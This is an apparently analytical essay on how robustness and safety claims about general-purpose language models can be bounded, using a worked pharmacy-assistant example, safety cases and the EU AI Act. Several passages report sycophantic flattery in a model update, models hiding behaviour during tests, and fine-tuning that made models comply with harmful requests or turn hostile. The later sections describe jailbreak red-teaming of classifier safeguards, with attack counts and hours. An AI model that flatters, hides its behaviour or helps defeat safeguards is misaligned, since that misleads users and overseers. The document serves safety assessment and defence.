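Few people would dispute that a robustness claim covers a range of conditions, since Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires one. But the range need not be an ODD. For example, a developer could claim that a model gives the same answers to a published set of questions when users misspell up to three letters. This claim specifies the inputs and the type of disturbance, but not who the users are or what they want. Someone who thinks every claim needs a domain can still accept it, because the published questions serve as a very small domain.

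Much of what a chatbot does is acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a piece of text, which could come from a non-native speaker who wants better English or a student who wants to disguise plagiarism. The model's answer could be the same in both cases, so nobody can say whether it is a failure without knowing more about the setting.

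Other properties depend much less on the setting. A programmer can prove that a sorting program puts any list into order without knowing who will use the program or what the list is for. Language models do not have such a complete specification, but a few of their properties depend almost as little on the setting. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in nearly any setting, so a developer can forbid them everywhere and try to limit how often the model produces them.

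Bloomfield and Rushby would ask why the developer chose nerve agents. They criticise the Seoul Commitments, the safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024, because nobody explained the choice of hazards and environments to consider. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt that a claim about nerve agents covers everything important, but the claim can still be true and testable.

A general-purpose model by itself may have almost any function. Once a company builds a medical adviser on it, the adviser has a specific function, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it feasible to analyse the adviser's hazards. A developer can also forbid certain uses in its terms of service, which narrows the range a little but still allows every use the developer did not think of.

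The premise that nobody can assess every use is more doubtful, because a developer may not have to assess uses one by one. Suppose a company draws three million conversations at random from last month's traffic and finds no harmful answers. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that at most about one in a million of last month's conversations contained a harmful answer, even though it never listed the uses.

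This would be strong evidence about last month's mixture of users. As with the drives into low sun, it would be much weaker evidence about a rare subject such as drug doses, and a hospital that starts using the model next month may ask about little else. The reviewers would also have to judge each answer without knowing what the user did with it. Last month's traffic is a domain too, but the company found it by sampling instead of declaring it in advance.

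Bloomfield and Rushby give another reason to doubt broad testing, using an example from Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, testers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Fixing these leaves the first system nearly free of serious faults, while the second still fails almost as often. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to resemble the second system. A declared domain would help only to the extent that it excludes the demands that trigger the rare faults.

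### Objections to requiring an ODD

One objection is that Khlaaf's categories help find hazards but do not set a boundary that a system could cross. A carmaker can restrict a car to light rain, and the car can measure the rain. But an entry such as "human health, end user" covers both a chatbot that explains how to treat a blister and one that calculates chemotherapy doses. If ISO's rule for broad attributes applied, a developer who declared "human health" would be responsible for all of medicine. Two of the categories, protected characteristics and assets, are not really operating conditions, since they describe who or what might be harmed.

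Khlaaf could reply that the categories are only a baseline and that the paper encourages organisations to refine them. A pharmacy might declare that its assistant answers adults' questions in English about medicines sold without a prescription, and has no access to patient records. This declaration is much closer to a carmaker's ODD, though some of its limits are harder to check than rainfall, because a question about cough syrup may really be about an overdose.

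Refinement also works differently when the conditions concern people. If a car performs poorly in rain, the carmaker can take rain out of the domain. If the skin cancer program performs poorly on dark skin, its developer could in principle declare a domain of light skin only. The robustness claim would then be accurate, but a clinic that relied on the program would give some of its patients worse care. Khlaaf's inclusion of protected characteristics makes sense for this reason, even though they would be strange limits to set. An assessor who has to consider race for every hazard will at least notice which patients the narrower domain leaves out.

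A further objection is that Khlaaf's risk index needs a frequency for each hazard, but Khlaaf leaves the method of finding one to future research, because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. In an example about biased text, Khlaaf classes the frequency as occasional, which means between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The example gives no unit for this hundredfold range, such as per answer or per user. Khlaaf's method supplies neither the limit on failures nor the level of confidence that a bounded claim needs.

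If nobody can estimate how often even the narrow skin cancer program fails, then the missing domain is not the only obstacle to a robustness claim for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby are less pessimistic about narrow uses. They think statistically valid testing could be enough where the stakes are modest, though they add that typical AI benchmarks do not meet that standard. For higher stakes, they would surround the model with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. Both approaches require a known use, so on their account a domain is necessary but not sufficient.

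A level 5 car has an unlimited ODD. If a carmaker can declare a domain that excludes nothing, a chatbot company could write "any text, any user, any purpose" and meet the requirement without making its claim any more precise. That declaration would not help anyone find the hazards, though it would prevent the company from saying after a failure that the user had gone outside the intended conditions.

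A level 5 car, however, has a fixed function, driving, and only its environment is open. A regulator can compare it with a competent human driver on the same road. A general-purpose model's function is open too, so the regulator does not know which human to compare it with. This reply supports Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the argument, in which hazards depend on both function and environment, better than a version that requires only a declared domain.

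People also do a great deal without an ODD. Someone who passes a driving test on a dry morning may legally drive in snow that evening, and a newly qualified doctor will meet illnesses that no examiner asked about. If a limited test can support such broad permission for a person, perhaps it could for a model. Licences do have limits, since a car licence does not cover heavy lorries. More importantly, examiners already know a lot about people. They can expect a learner who brakes sensibly for a child to slow down on ice, because generations of learners have done so.

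Bloomfield and Rushby make a related point using a distinction from the security writer Bruce Schneier. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend well and the friend is human like them. They trust the postal service because rules and laws constrain it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that only the second kind of trust suits AI, and that people place the first kind in fluent chatbots without any technical basis.

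Part of their reasoning is out of date, because they describe language models as having no model of the world and expect frequent failures, and models have since become much more capable. Their reply to the licensing comparison does not depend on models being weak, because a very capable model may still fail where no competent person would. A test that predicts well for people may predict badly for a system that learned in a different way. If developers could show over many releases that a set of tests reliably predicted behaviour in other settings, the comparison with licensing would become much stronger.

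### Strong and weak conclusions

The argument's strong conclusion is that nobody can support any robustness claim about a system with no declared domain. Its weaker conclusion is that nobody can support such a claim about the model as a whole, although claims about particular uses remain possible.

Khlaaf holds the weaker conclusion. Khlaaf calls evaluating general models intractable because they have so many applications, and recommends assessing each one separately. The paper is also about safety, which Khlaaf defines as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, as distinct from security, which means protecting the system from hostile surroundings. Khlaaf allows that a threat can count as a type of hazard, so an assessment could include attackers, but does not argue that every claim about resisting attackers needs an ODD.

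Bloomfield and Rushby come closer to the strong conclusion, since they call assurance without a known application impossible. But they mean assurance in their demanding sense, and they still see value in making the general model as reliable as possible. They also ask which general claims about such models would be most useful to application developers. One possibility they discuss comes from nuclear engineering, where designers choose justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, instead of considering every possible event. They doubt that anyone could list enough such cases for AI.

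Gebru and Torres state the strong conclusion about undefined systems such as AGI, but none of these authors clearly defends it for the language models that companies sell today. The examples of the misspelled questions, last month's traffic and the nerve agent count against it. The weaker conclusion is much more convincing for broad properties such as "safe" or "reliable", which depend on what people use the model for. A company that accepts it can still claim that its model is reliable as a pharmacy assistant, if somebody has declared the pharmacy's conditions and tested the assistant within them. The pharmacy may know very little about the model, whose developer may know very little about pharmacies.

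## The view that the claim belongs to each deployment

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, think that people can only judge a system's safety in the setting where it is used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they call this downstream safety. Upstream safety is the work that developers do on the model itself, whatever its eventual use, such as testing whether it can help someone make a bomb. The three engineers think a sound claim about a pharmacy assistant needs the knowledge of both the pharmacy and the model's developer.

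Supporters of this view give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. A safety case for the factory would be little help in the care home, even though the robot is identical.

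The York engineers go further than Khlaaf in explaining what a developer's evidence can contribute to the assessment of each use.

### A claim for a pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a general-purpose model. When a customer asks a question, the assistant searches the leaflets of 200 medicines the chain sells without a prescription, and the model writes an answer from the results (retrieval-augmented generation). The chain's claim might look like this, with illustrative figures.

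| Part of the claim | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Property | Never recommends more than the leaflet's maximum dose or approves a combination that the leaflet rules out; passes questions outside the domain to a pharmacist |
| Domain | Adults typing in English on the chain's website about 200 listed medicines; no access to patient records |
| Disturbances | Spelling mistakes, foreign brand names, customers who forget to mention other medicines |
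| Attackers | A customer who lies or argues for up to an hour to get a dangerous answer; nobody who can alter the model, its instructions or the leaflets |
| Limit on failures | One forbidden answer per 100,000 questions, from honest customers and attackers together |
| Confidence | 95% |

A reviewer can check most answers against the leaflets without knowing what the customer did next. By the rule of three, the chain needs about 300,000 answers without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At 1,000 questions a day, that would take 300 days. Testing with simulated customers would be quicker, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that those customers resemble real ones.

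The property omits some harms. A customer with chest pain might ask for the maximum dose of an antacid and get the correct figure but need an ambulance. The chain would have to notice this hazard and add it to the property. The York method is largely about finding such hazards.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues propose a safety case in four linked parts, which they call the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. In the pharmacy's case, the parts would cover the following:

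- The ethics argument concerns whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. Customers who speak little English gain nothing from the assistant, and they lose if the chain cuts counter staff because of it.
- The system safety argument covers the whole service, including the website, the leaflet search and the pharmacists. It has to show that the service is safe both inside and outside its declared context. If the assistant passes a question to a pharmacist at 3 a.m. and nobody is on duty, the fallback has failed.
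- The purpose-specific model argument concerns whether the model, as the chain has adapted it, meets the safety requirements that come from the system argument. The leaflet search can be justified here.
- The general-purpose model argument contains the developer's evidence about dangerous capabilities and guardrails, mostly from evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

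The ethics argument rests on one or more system arguments, each of which rests on one or more model arguments. A purpose-specific argument can draw on a general-purpose one, so the pharmacy can use the developer's tests to support its own, narrower claim.

Upstream evidence needs some interpretation before it is useful. A developer may know that its model does worse on material unlike its training data without knowing what will go wrong in a pharmacy. McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting a method from chemical engineering in which analysts apply a set of prompts, such as "omission", "too much" and "other than", to each function of a plant. In the pharmacy, an omission might be failing to mention that a cold remedy contains paracetamol, so that a customer who already takes paracetamol tablets doubles the dose. "Too much" might be recommending a dose above the maximum, and "other than"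 might be confusing two products with similar names.

Habli and colleagues give an example of engineers improving a system by starting from a hazard. The system, designed for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden changes in the dose can harm patients, and the system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers gave the system information about the change in dose, penalised large changes, and retrained it, and the figure fell to 8%. This was still higher than the clinicians' rate, so the engineers would have to justify the difference in the system argument or add another safeguard.

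A separate monitor could serve as a safeguard. For a drone, a simple program can stop an AI component from sending sudden large changes of direction to the propellers, which may reduce how much engineers have to prove about the AI. The pharmacy could similarly use an ordinary program to check each dose in an answer and block any above the leaflet's maximum. It would catch "take twelve tablets" but probably miss "take another if it still hurts".

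A safety case should also cover the system's whole life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as part of a wider criticism of how AI developers use safety cases. They observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test aircraft do not crash. The pharmacy's case would start when the chain chooses a model and continue until it retires the assistant.

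There is not much evidence yet that this works for general-purpose AI. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool, and that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Most of the worked examples in the BIG paper involve narrow systems, such as the sepsis one, and the paper calls for more case studies.

### Failure targets and jailbreak rates

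McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while AI developers report jailbreaks that succeed in tens of percent of attempts. They say the significance of this gap depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks largely lack.

Part of the reason is that the two figures count different things. The engineering target is a share of all operations, whereas the jailbreak rate is a share of attacks. Suppose one question in 10,000 to the pharmacy assistant is an attempt to get dangerous advice, and 20% of these attempts succeed. Then attackers cause 20 forbidden answers per million questions:

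1/10,000 × 0.2 = 20 per million

Twenty dangerous answers per million is twice the pharmacy's limit of ten, so the claim fails, but by much less than comparing 20% with one in 100,000 suggests. If the dose monitor catches 90% of the dangerous answers, two per million remain, which leaves most of the limit for ordinary mistakes.

McDermid and colleagues suggest a similar way to interpret Google DeepMind's plan to keep incidents below a set level. For the most severe harms, even one incident seems too many. But if "incident" means that an attack triggered one of several safeguards, a non-zero target could be acceptable, since the others would still have to fail before anyone was hurt.

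This reasoning fails if the safeguards share a weakness, as a car's cameras and its visibility monitor may in fog. If the pharmacy used the same language model to check its own answers, an argument that fooled the model once might fool it again. If the check then caught only 30% of the dangerous answers, fourteen per million would remain, which exceeds the limit. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure and warn that even two different models may share limitations if trained on the same data.

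The share of attacks is also an assumption that can change suddenly. If somebody posts a working jailbreak online and one question in 1,000 becomes an attack, the 20 per million becomes 200 before the monitor and 20 after it. Context can also make a given jailbreak rate more dangerous as well as less. A 20% success rate would be intolerable for a system that controlled an insulin pump, even if attacks were very rare, because one success could kill the patient.

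### Supplying a model as a safety element out of context

Suppliers design many car parts before they know which car will contain them. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes conditions of use and safety requirements, develops the part to meet them, and documents the assumptions. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a car, has to check that the assumptions hold in that car. If an assumption does not hold, either the car or the part has to change.

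For example, a chip supplier might assume the car has a separate circuit that cuts the power if the chip stops responding for ten milliseconds. The supplier's safety evidence then depends on that circuit, so a carmaker that leaves it out cannot rely on the evidence, however good the chip is.

A model developer could in principle do the same. It might promise that the model contradicts a supplied document in at most one answer in 10,000, assuming that the document is in English and under 2,000 words, the integrator has not retrained the model, and users cannot change its instructions. The pharmacy would check that its leaflets and setup met these conditions, and add its dose monitor to bring the rate down to one in 100,000. The developer could make the same promise to a hotel that answers questions from its booking terms. Neither customer would need to tell the developer much about its business.

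McDermid and colleagues doubt that the approach works well even for simpler parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or just one or two at the back. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible arrangements than the motor, which had only a handful.

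Their objection is strongest if the developer tries to cover every use. It could instead cover a few assumed uses and let other customers gather their own evidence. The assumptions would still be hard to state precisely. A carmaker can measure how quickly a circuit cuts the power, but whether a customer's question is "about the supplied document" is often a matter of judgement. Small changes in the integrator's instructions can also change a model's behaviour, so the pharmacy would have to retest the model with those instructions as well as check the list of assumptions.

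The integrator may not have enough information to do this well. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, notes that companies deploying general-purpose AI often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to assess the likelihood of harm accurately. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, examine this problem for closed-source models in safety-critical settings, where a component's development can be too complex for established methods that depend on context. Chip suppliers also keep secrets, but they can usually explain which faults their chips may develop and how often, which model developers cannot yet do reliably for their models.

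### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act separates duties for general-purpose models from duties for systems with a particular purpose. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. An intended purpose is fairly close to an ODD, although the provider can write it in ordinary prose and does not have to make its limits measurable.

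The Act places its strictest duties for particular systems on those it classes as high-risk, for instance because they select job applicants or form part of a regulated product. An assistant that repeats leaflets may fall outside this class, but one that recommends a treatment for a customer's symptoms may count as a medical device, which would make it high-risk if the device needs outside approval.

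| Who | Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | 53 | Document the model and inform companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 55 | Test the model, including with attacks; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and tampering | 2 August 2025 |
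| Provider of a high-risk system | 15 | Make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure for its intended purpose | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products |
| Company that turns an existing system to a high-risk purpose | 25 | Take on the provider's duties | With the high-risk rules |

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Article 15 requires resistance to errors in the system's surroundings and to outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, including with adversarial examples. It sets no numerical limit, so the pharmacy would have to choose and defend its own limit of one in 100,000.

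Under Article 25, a company cannot avoid responsibility by buying a ready-made chatbot. If the pharmacy chain bought a customer service bot and set it to recommend treatments, the chain could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would then have to share information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A supplier can therefore avoid much of this duty by adding a sentence to its terms. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53, so a pharmacy that used such a model might receive very little information.

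The dates in the table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to 21 October 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the others were still in development. The European Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice.

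The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026 but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe (*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

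The upstream duties are therefore enforceable now, but if the pharmacy's assistant is a medical device, the AI Act's robustness duty will not apply to the pharmacy until August 2028. The York engineers would probably dislike this sequence, although medical device law already applies to such an assistant.

### Using ODDs for high-risk systems

*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024), written before the AI Act was final, proposes using ODDs to meet the Act's requirements. It pairs the ODD with behaviour competencies, the things a system must be able to do within its domain. For the pharmacy, one competency might be asking which other medicines a customer takes before answering a question about drug combinations.

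In their process, developers specify the domain and competencies, use them to classify the system's risk, and choose deliberate disturbances to test it with. They run the tests, measure the results, and compare what the tests covered with the intended use. They then look at the known failures and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The covered part of the intended use becomes the permitted use, and the rest becomes a restriction.

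A developer can draw the boundary around the conditions it has tested successfully, or it can exclude the failures it knows about, with a safety margin. The pharmacy might allow only the 200 medicines it has tested, or allow everything it sells except the medicines on which the assistant has made mistakes. The second method is riskier for a language model, because the developer may not have found most of the failures, and it is hard to know which other medicines are similar enough to the known failures to fall within the margin.

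Stettinger and colleagues express the residual risk at deployment as the target operational domain minus the covered ODD. The subtraction helps list the uncovered conditions, but the risk also depends on how often those conditions occur and what the system does in them. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's questions fall outside the domain, for example because they concern children, and the assistant answers one in 500 of these dangerously instead of passing them on. The assistant would then give ten dangerous answers per 100,000 questions, which is ten times the limit, even if every answer inside the domain were perfect.

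Most of the paper's domain attributes come from driving and other transport, and the paper acknowledges that extending ODDs to AI in general is hard because each field adds its own conditions. The method gives the pharmacy chain a sensible order of work, but the chain would still have to decide how to describe a customer's question.

### One model behind many deployments

Claims about separate deployments can miss a failure that affects all of them. For example, 500 services built on one model might each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, for an average of five failures per year. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more services fail in the same year is below one in a million. If they all come from one weakness in the model, all 500 services fail in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years. An auditor who read the 500 safety cases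 one at a time would find the same 1% in each and could not tell which situation applied.

ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), a submission to an EU consultation, describes general-purpose models as potential "singular points of failure" for countless applications. McDermid and colleagues compare this problem to what aviation engineers call a particular risk, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They suggest that regulators for shipping, medicine and other fields assess the uses in their own areas, while national AI regulators watch for effects across areas, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing together.

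This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means somebody also has to make claims about the model. Habli and colleagues accept this, and one of their concluding remarks is headed "Context is Key, but Capability Assurance is Essential".

### Fine-tuning and updates

The pharmacy chain may want to fine-tune the model by training it further on the chain's own examples, such as 5,000 past conversations between pharmacists and customers. The developer tested the model's safety before this training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on an ordinary set of instructions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 5.5% to 31.8%.

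Narrow training can also change a model's behavior on subjects far from the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

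A pharmacist's conversations are very different from sabotaged code, and these models are no longer current, so the percentages do not predict what would happen to the pharmacy's assistant. But they give the chain good reason to repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning, if the developer will share them. The law may not require the developer to share them. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and the pharmacy would use a tiny fraction of that.

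Updates cause a similar problem without any action by the pharmacy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said that its offline tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. A pharmacy assistant with the same fault might agree with a customer who insisted that a double dose was fine.

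If the developer replaces the model every four months, the chain collects about 120,000 live questions on each version. A clean record on those supports a limit of about one in 40,000, and the chain never reaches its 300,000 on any one version. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineering has concentrated on the decision to deploy and scrutinized later updates less, so the chain cannot simply copy existing practice for updates.

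The chain could ask to stay on one version until the developer retires it. It could also save its customers' questions, with their permission, and test each new version on all of them before switching. The dose monitor would automate much of the checking. Replaying conversations is imperfect, though, because a customer's second message depends on the answer to the first, and the new version may answer differently. Habli and colleagues recommend a dynamic safety case that changes with new evidence, but somebody has to pay for that evidence every time the model changes.

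### Chatbots and agents with no single deployment

McDermid and colleagues distinguish applications that companies build on a general-purpose model from direct use, in which people use the model for whatever they like. They think connecting upstream and downstream safety is important only for the applications. People mostly use a consumer chatbot directly. Someone may ask it about a child's fever, a tax return and a broken boiler in the same conversation, with no integrator to check the developer's assumptions.

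The developer could make separate claims for common uses. It might state and test one failure limit for questions about over-the-counter medicines and another for tax questions. These claims would cover some of what users do, but many conversations would fall outside the declared uses, and users would rarely know whether a claim applied.

Operating conditions are harder still to specify for agents, which can take actions such as sending email or making purchases, because their surroundings change with each task. A pharmacy that uses an agent only to reorder stock can describe that job and cap the orders. The developer of a personal agent does not know which accounts people will connect or what they will ask the agent to do with them.

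*Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026), also from York, advises organisations with riskier uses to build a wider system around the AI tool to compensate for its potential to go wrong. This may take as much effort as building custom software, and the result may not be viable even if a prototype worked well. Unlike a hospital or a pharmacy chain, someone using a chatbot on their phone cannot do this work.

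A very cautious pharmacy assistant may also push people towards using a general chatbot directly. If the assistant passes one question in three to a pharmacist who takes an hour to reply, some customers will ask the chatbot instead, which carries no claim about medicines. The chain's failure rate would look excellent because the people with the hardest questions would have left.

For direct use, the York position relies mostly on the general-purpose part of the BIG argument. Habli and colleagues think some capabilities are concerning in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests. They recommend that developers show with high confidence that their models do not behave this way, then assess the safety risk once they know where the models will be used. A developer can look for such behaviour before it has any customers, but it still has to decide which harms to cover and how hard testers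 should try to elicit them.

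## The view that a claim can be bounded by harm and attacker effort

Some developers leave a model's uses open and claim only that its safeguards hold for a specified class of harm, kind of attacker, amount of effort and route of access, such as the company's website. Safe makers do much the same when they rate a safe to resist a skilled burglar with ordinary tools for 30 minutes. That rating is very useful to a jeweller whose guard comes round every 20 minutes, although a burglar with much more time would get in.

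Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published test results for several generations of such safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked some early prototypes for Anthropic and has published guidance on evaluating them.

### Anthropic's 2025 claim about weapons questions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop people without scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reasoned that such a person needs detailed, correct answers to nearly all of a long series of questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A single leaked answer would therefore not help much, but a universal jailbreak would, because it in effect removes the model's safeguards.

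Their safeguards are classifiers, here language models given extra training to recognise forbidden content. One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The researchers listed kinds of content that were permitted (such as explaining school chemistry) and forbidden (such as purifying restricted chemicals), then trained the classifiers on examples of each written by a language model.

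About 183 people took an active part in a test of a prototype, out of 405 invited from 800 applicants. They had two months to find a single jailbreak that would make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if a language model judged that it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they were told which of the answers they obtained had counted and could try again.

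The testers sent in 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

One report appeared to describe a completely successful attack, but the researchers traced it to an installation mistake that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it against the classifiers. A claim about the whole service would have to count it, because a real attacker wouldn't care which component had failed.

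The result fits the five-part form fairly well.

| Part of the claim | Anthropic's 2025 prototype |
|---|---|
| Property | No single jailbreak gets answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Domain | Chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the prototype classifiers; any user, any purpose |
| Attackers | About 183 active testers with prize money, knowledge of the design and some feedback; more than 3,000 hours in total |
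| Limit on failures | One universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of testing |
| Confidence | 95% |

The last two rows use the rule of three, because Sharma and colleagues reported no failures and gave no upper limit on the failure rate. The calculation treats all hours of testing as alike, which is doubtful because testers learn as they go. The 3,000 hours also average only about 16 for each active tester, so we learn little from the test about one person who works on the problem full time for three months.

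The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The researchers therefore built another version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and tested it automatically with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of about 19 conversations that could be due to chance. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

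So the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% belong to different systems. Anyone who quotes them together is describing a system that nobody tested.

### What later testers found

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline.

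One success in 3,700 hours would refute a plain statement that the safeguards were robust to universal jailbreaks, but it is well within the table's limit of one per 1,000 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were different, and the classifiers probably were too.

Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have fixed them.

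A year later, another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reported further tests of the older design and of three replacements. It defined a high-risk jailbreak as one that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The compute figures below are relative to a "joint" classifier, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

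| System | Testing effort | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 queries | 13 | Four, at half detail | About 67% |
| Joint classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 | One, at half detail | 100% |
| Two stages, with a cheap filter first | 569,000 queries | 5 | None, at full detail | About 19% |
| Final system | More than 1,700 hours | Lowest rate of the four | None, at full detail | Under 2.5% |

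Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four jailbreaks that beat the older design on every question, and 100 hours to find the one that beat the joint classifier.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Testers found high-risk jailbreaks less than half as often per query with the joint classifier as with the older design, but they found only two with the joint classifier and 13 with the older design. If the systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the joint classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The standard for counting a jailbreak also changed, so one that extracted 60% of the detail on every question would count against the joint classifier but not in the "full detail" entries.

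Who the attackers are matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The clean record in the table is accurate for the testers who produced it, but a claim that specified only the number of queries would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

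When the researchers ran the final system alongside the live service, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. By the rule of three, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak support an upper limit of about one per 570 hours, or one per 14 weeks of full-time work by one person.

A successful attacker may also get a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very hard science questions, and it answered 74% correctly. Its score fell to 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's capability less.

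### From hours to expected harm

A limit in hours does not by itself show that a model is safe enough to release. As a rough illustration only, Sharma and colleagues supposed that making a weapon takes a number of steps and that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed help with all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, although a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next.

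*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Three of the six researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the paper follows the institute's five-step guidance. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attacker and in which scenario, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking after release, and combines all this into an argument.

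Their attacker is a novice, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires people more skilled than that to attack the safeguards, and records how long each tester takes to get each harmful request answered. It then converts the hours into harm with what the researchers call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who spends time t. Experts estimate a, D and f. The developer calculates R for a world with the guarded assistant and for a world without it, and the difference is the uplift.

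The testers' hours enter through p. Suppose an attacker needs r answers, makes Q requests a day, and spends E(r) in total on getting past the safeguards. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

so the attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but later. Some give up before they get there.

In an example with invented figures, there are ten attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and the safeguards triple the time it takes to get any given amount of help.

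| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
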